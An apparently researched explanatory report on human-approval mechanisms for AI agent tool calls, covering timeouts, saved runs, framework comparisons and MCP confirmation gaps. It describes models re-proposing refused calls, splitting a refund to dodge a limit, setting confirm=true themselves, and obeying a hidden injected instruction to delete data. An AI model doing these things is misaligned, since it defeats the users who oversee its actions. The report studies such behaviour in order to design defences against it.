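*CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts tool calls into allowed, forbidden and unclear, and asks the user about the unclear ones. The agent pauses until the user answers or a time limit expires. If the user refuses or the time runs out, the system blocks the call and logs it. If silence counted as approval, a harmful call could run whenever the user was away.

According to Pydantic's *Handle Deferred Tool Calls*, Pydantic AI can also refuse every waiting call in a group when the time limit expires and tell the model that no decision arrived. The run continues, so the model can explain to the user what happened.

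Blocking a call when the user doesn't answer within a time limit prevents harm from that call, but like a refusal, it can leave a job half done. It helps to log timeouts separately from refusals, because a user who missed the question may still want to see it, while one who refused shouldn't be asked again.

If the harness waits instead, it should save the run, because a program waiting only in memory is lost if the computer restarts. Code Mode can replay a program after a restart because its log is in permanent storage. With Quasar's approval loop, the harness could instead save the rewritten program and continue from it days later, as long as the results in it can be stored. This would work because no call is running when the loop asks the user, and the rewritten program already contains every result so far.

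A saved run needs protection against late or forged answers. In Code Mode, a late approval can't resume a run that has already ended. Pydantic AI can give each waiting request a token, which the developer might attach to the buttons in a chat message. Anyone with the token can approve the calls and even change their arguments, so the documentation advises treating it like a password and checking who is answering. The framework records a name with each answer but doesn't verify the name.

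### When the agent asks again

After a refusal, a model may propose the same call again because it has lost track of the refusal or because the task still requires the result. Each repeat gives the user another chance to approve a harmful call by mistake. If a user refuses a harmful call 60% of the time, and each answer is independent, they will refuse it three times in a row only 22% of the time. Many people would recognise a repeated request, so the real figure may be higher, but the harness shouldn't rely on users noticing.

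The simplest protection is to remember refusals. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, lets a user's answer apply to later calls. Its Python guide, *Human in the loop*, explains that these lasting answers stay with the run when the application saves it and later resumes it. But a lasting refusal can be too broad, because a user who refuses one email to Lee may still want the agent to send Lee a different one.

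A harness that looks only for exact repeats of a refused call would miss a refused email if the model resubmits it with a new subject line. For emails, the harness could compare only the recipient and the file, and mark any match as a repeat with a message such as "You refused a similar email four minutes ago."

Telling the model why a call was refused helps it find an acceptable plan, but can also help it get around the rule. Pydantic's example of a refusal message is "Refunds over $100 need a manager." A model that reads this might split a $150 refund into two of $75. Trident's policies can guard against this by counting earlier calls as well as checking each new one.

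Trident also shows the planning model only whether a call succeeded or failed, not whether a person reviewed it. Each reply that might depend on the user's decision uses one bit of a fixed budget. With ten bits, the model can get at most ten such replies, which also limits repeated requests. A user who wants to allow more calls of a kind can request a new rule in their own words. A separate model drafts the rule, and ordinary code checks it against the administrator's policy. The rule takes effect once the user confirms it and expires at the end of the task.

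### What current frameworks do

None of the main frameworks' documentation describes an approval loop like Quasar's.

Microsoft Agent Framework asks the user to approve the program as a whole. Microsoft's *CodeAct in Agent Framework* (2026) explains that the framework asks once, before running the code, if any tool available to the program requires approval, even one the program never uses. For the meeting program, the user would have to decide before the calendar lookup, when the code identifies each recipient only as `to=person`. They could allow all twelve emails or none.

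Microsoft's *CodeAct* therefore recommends keeping tools that need individual approval outside the program, where the model calls them directly. This gives up part of the benefit of code actions. In Microsoft's test, which totalled eight customers' orders, putting the tools inside a program cut the time from 27.8 to 13.2 seconds and the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) from 6,890 to 2,489. A developer can also offer the same tool both ways, but then the approval rule depends on how the model calls it. Microsoft described approval of individual calls inside a program as a possible future addition.

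Cloudflare's Code Mode asks about individual calls inside a program, one at a time. A refusal ends the run, so if the user approves the first ten emails and refuses the one to Lee, ten people receive the agenda and Kim, who comes last, gets nothing. Developers can't safely batch the calls by starting them together, because the calls might arrive in a different order on the next replay and cause an error. Cloudflare labels Code Mode experimental. A pending approval expires at a time the developer sets, according to Cloudflare's *Human in the loop*, which recommends a different mechanism for approvals that may take months.

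Pydantic AI groups direct calls and accepts a different answer for each. When a program makes a call that needs approval, the call goes to a function that the developer must supply and that can ask the user. Without that function, the call fails and the model gets an error. An optional "eager" mode starts running a program before the model has finished writing it. Developers who rely on approving the whole program should leave this mode off, because the approval check comes only after the model has finished writing, when some lines have already run.

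The OpenAI Agents SDK also collects waiting calls. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes how it pauses the run, returns the calls to the application and later resumes from the saved state. The user doesn't have to answer every call at once. They could approve eleven emails and leave Lee's for later, and the SDK would send the eleven and pause again.

With Anthropic's programmatic tool calling, the developer's application runs each tool, so the application decides whether and how to ask the user for approval. Anthropic saves the program's environment after about five minutes without activity, and the application can restore it for 30 days. But waiting calls still have a four-minute limit, so the program can't continue from that point if the user takes longer to answer.

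| | One answer covers | Groups waiting calls | Allows mixed answers | Saves and resumes a paused run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework | The whole program | No, asks before it starts | No | No half-finished program to save |
| Cloudflare Code Mode | One call | No | No, a refusal ends the run | Yes |
| Pydantic AI | One call | Yes, for direct calls | Yes | Yes, for direct calls |
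| OpenAI Agents SDK | One call | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Up to the application | Up to the application | Up to the application | Environment only, as calls time out |

The two frameworks that handle groups best do so for calls the model makes directly. A developer could get one request for all twelve emails this way, but the model would have to copy the agendas into the calls itself.

### Who asks when a tool comes from outside

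Many agents get their tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside software. An MCP *server* offers tools, such as one that deletes records from a database. The *host* is the application the user works in, such as a coding assistant. It runs the model and forwards the model's calls to the server.

The host can ask the user for approval before it forwards a call. The server can also ask by sending the host a question to show the user (*elicitation* in MCP), but only if the host supports this. The MCP standard recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but it doesn't enforce this or specify what a server should do when the host can't show the question.

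Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined the source code of 41 popular open-source products: 25 applications and 16 toolkits for building agents. They looked at what happens to an ordinary MCP call under the default settings:

| Default behaviour | Products |
|---|---|
| Asks the user | 7 |
| Asks unless the tool's labels mark it as safe | 1 |
| Lets a language model decide | 1 |
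| Has no approval step | 32 |

The 32 include all 16 toolkits. Pydantic AI, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK each have an approval option that is off by default. LangChain, another widely used toolkit, forwards MCP calls without asking and offers human approval as a separate component that the developer has to add.

From a sample of 1,000 code repositories, Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of servers' destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). They count a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, so `send_email` would qualify.

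Some tools have a confirmation step, but the model can complete it by setting `confirm=true`. The researchers tested this with a list that the agent had to read, which contained a hidden instruction to delete a second note. Even when the hidden text didn't mention the setting, the models set it themselves in 127 of 169 attempted deletions. Elicitation often fails in a similar way. Of 168 tools that ask the user by default, only 38 refuse to run if the host can't show the question. Another 100 fall back on a setting that the model controls, and 30 go ahead without asking.

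When the researchers paired each destructive tool in their sample with each application, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. Across all 41 products, the share was 74.9%. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered the application share to 47.5%. These are shares of possible combinations, not of users or calls, and people can change the defaults. AI agents traced the source code, though a second agent from a different vendor agreed on all 20 products it checked.

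Most of the gap would close if every host asked by default about each tool not labelled as read-only or non-destructive. The unapproved share would fall to 5.4%, or to at least 10.6% counting tools that the researchers' automatic search missed. But users would get many more needless requests. For tools that the search wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs in which an application asks would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

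Requiring every server to refuse calls unless it could ask the user itself would be worse. Across all 41 products, 79.4% of pairs would end in a refusal, because most hosts don't show the server's question. In 14.4% of all pairs, the user would already have approved the call in the host, but the server couldn't detect that. Yao and colleagues suggest extending MCP so that a host can declare that it obtains human approval. Servers would then refuse only when no one had been asked.
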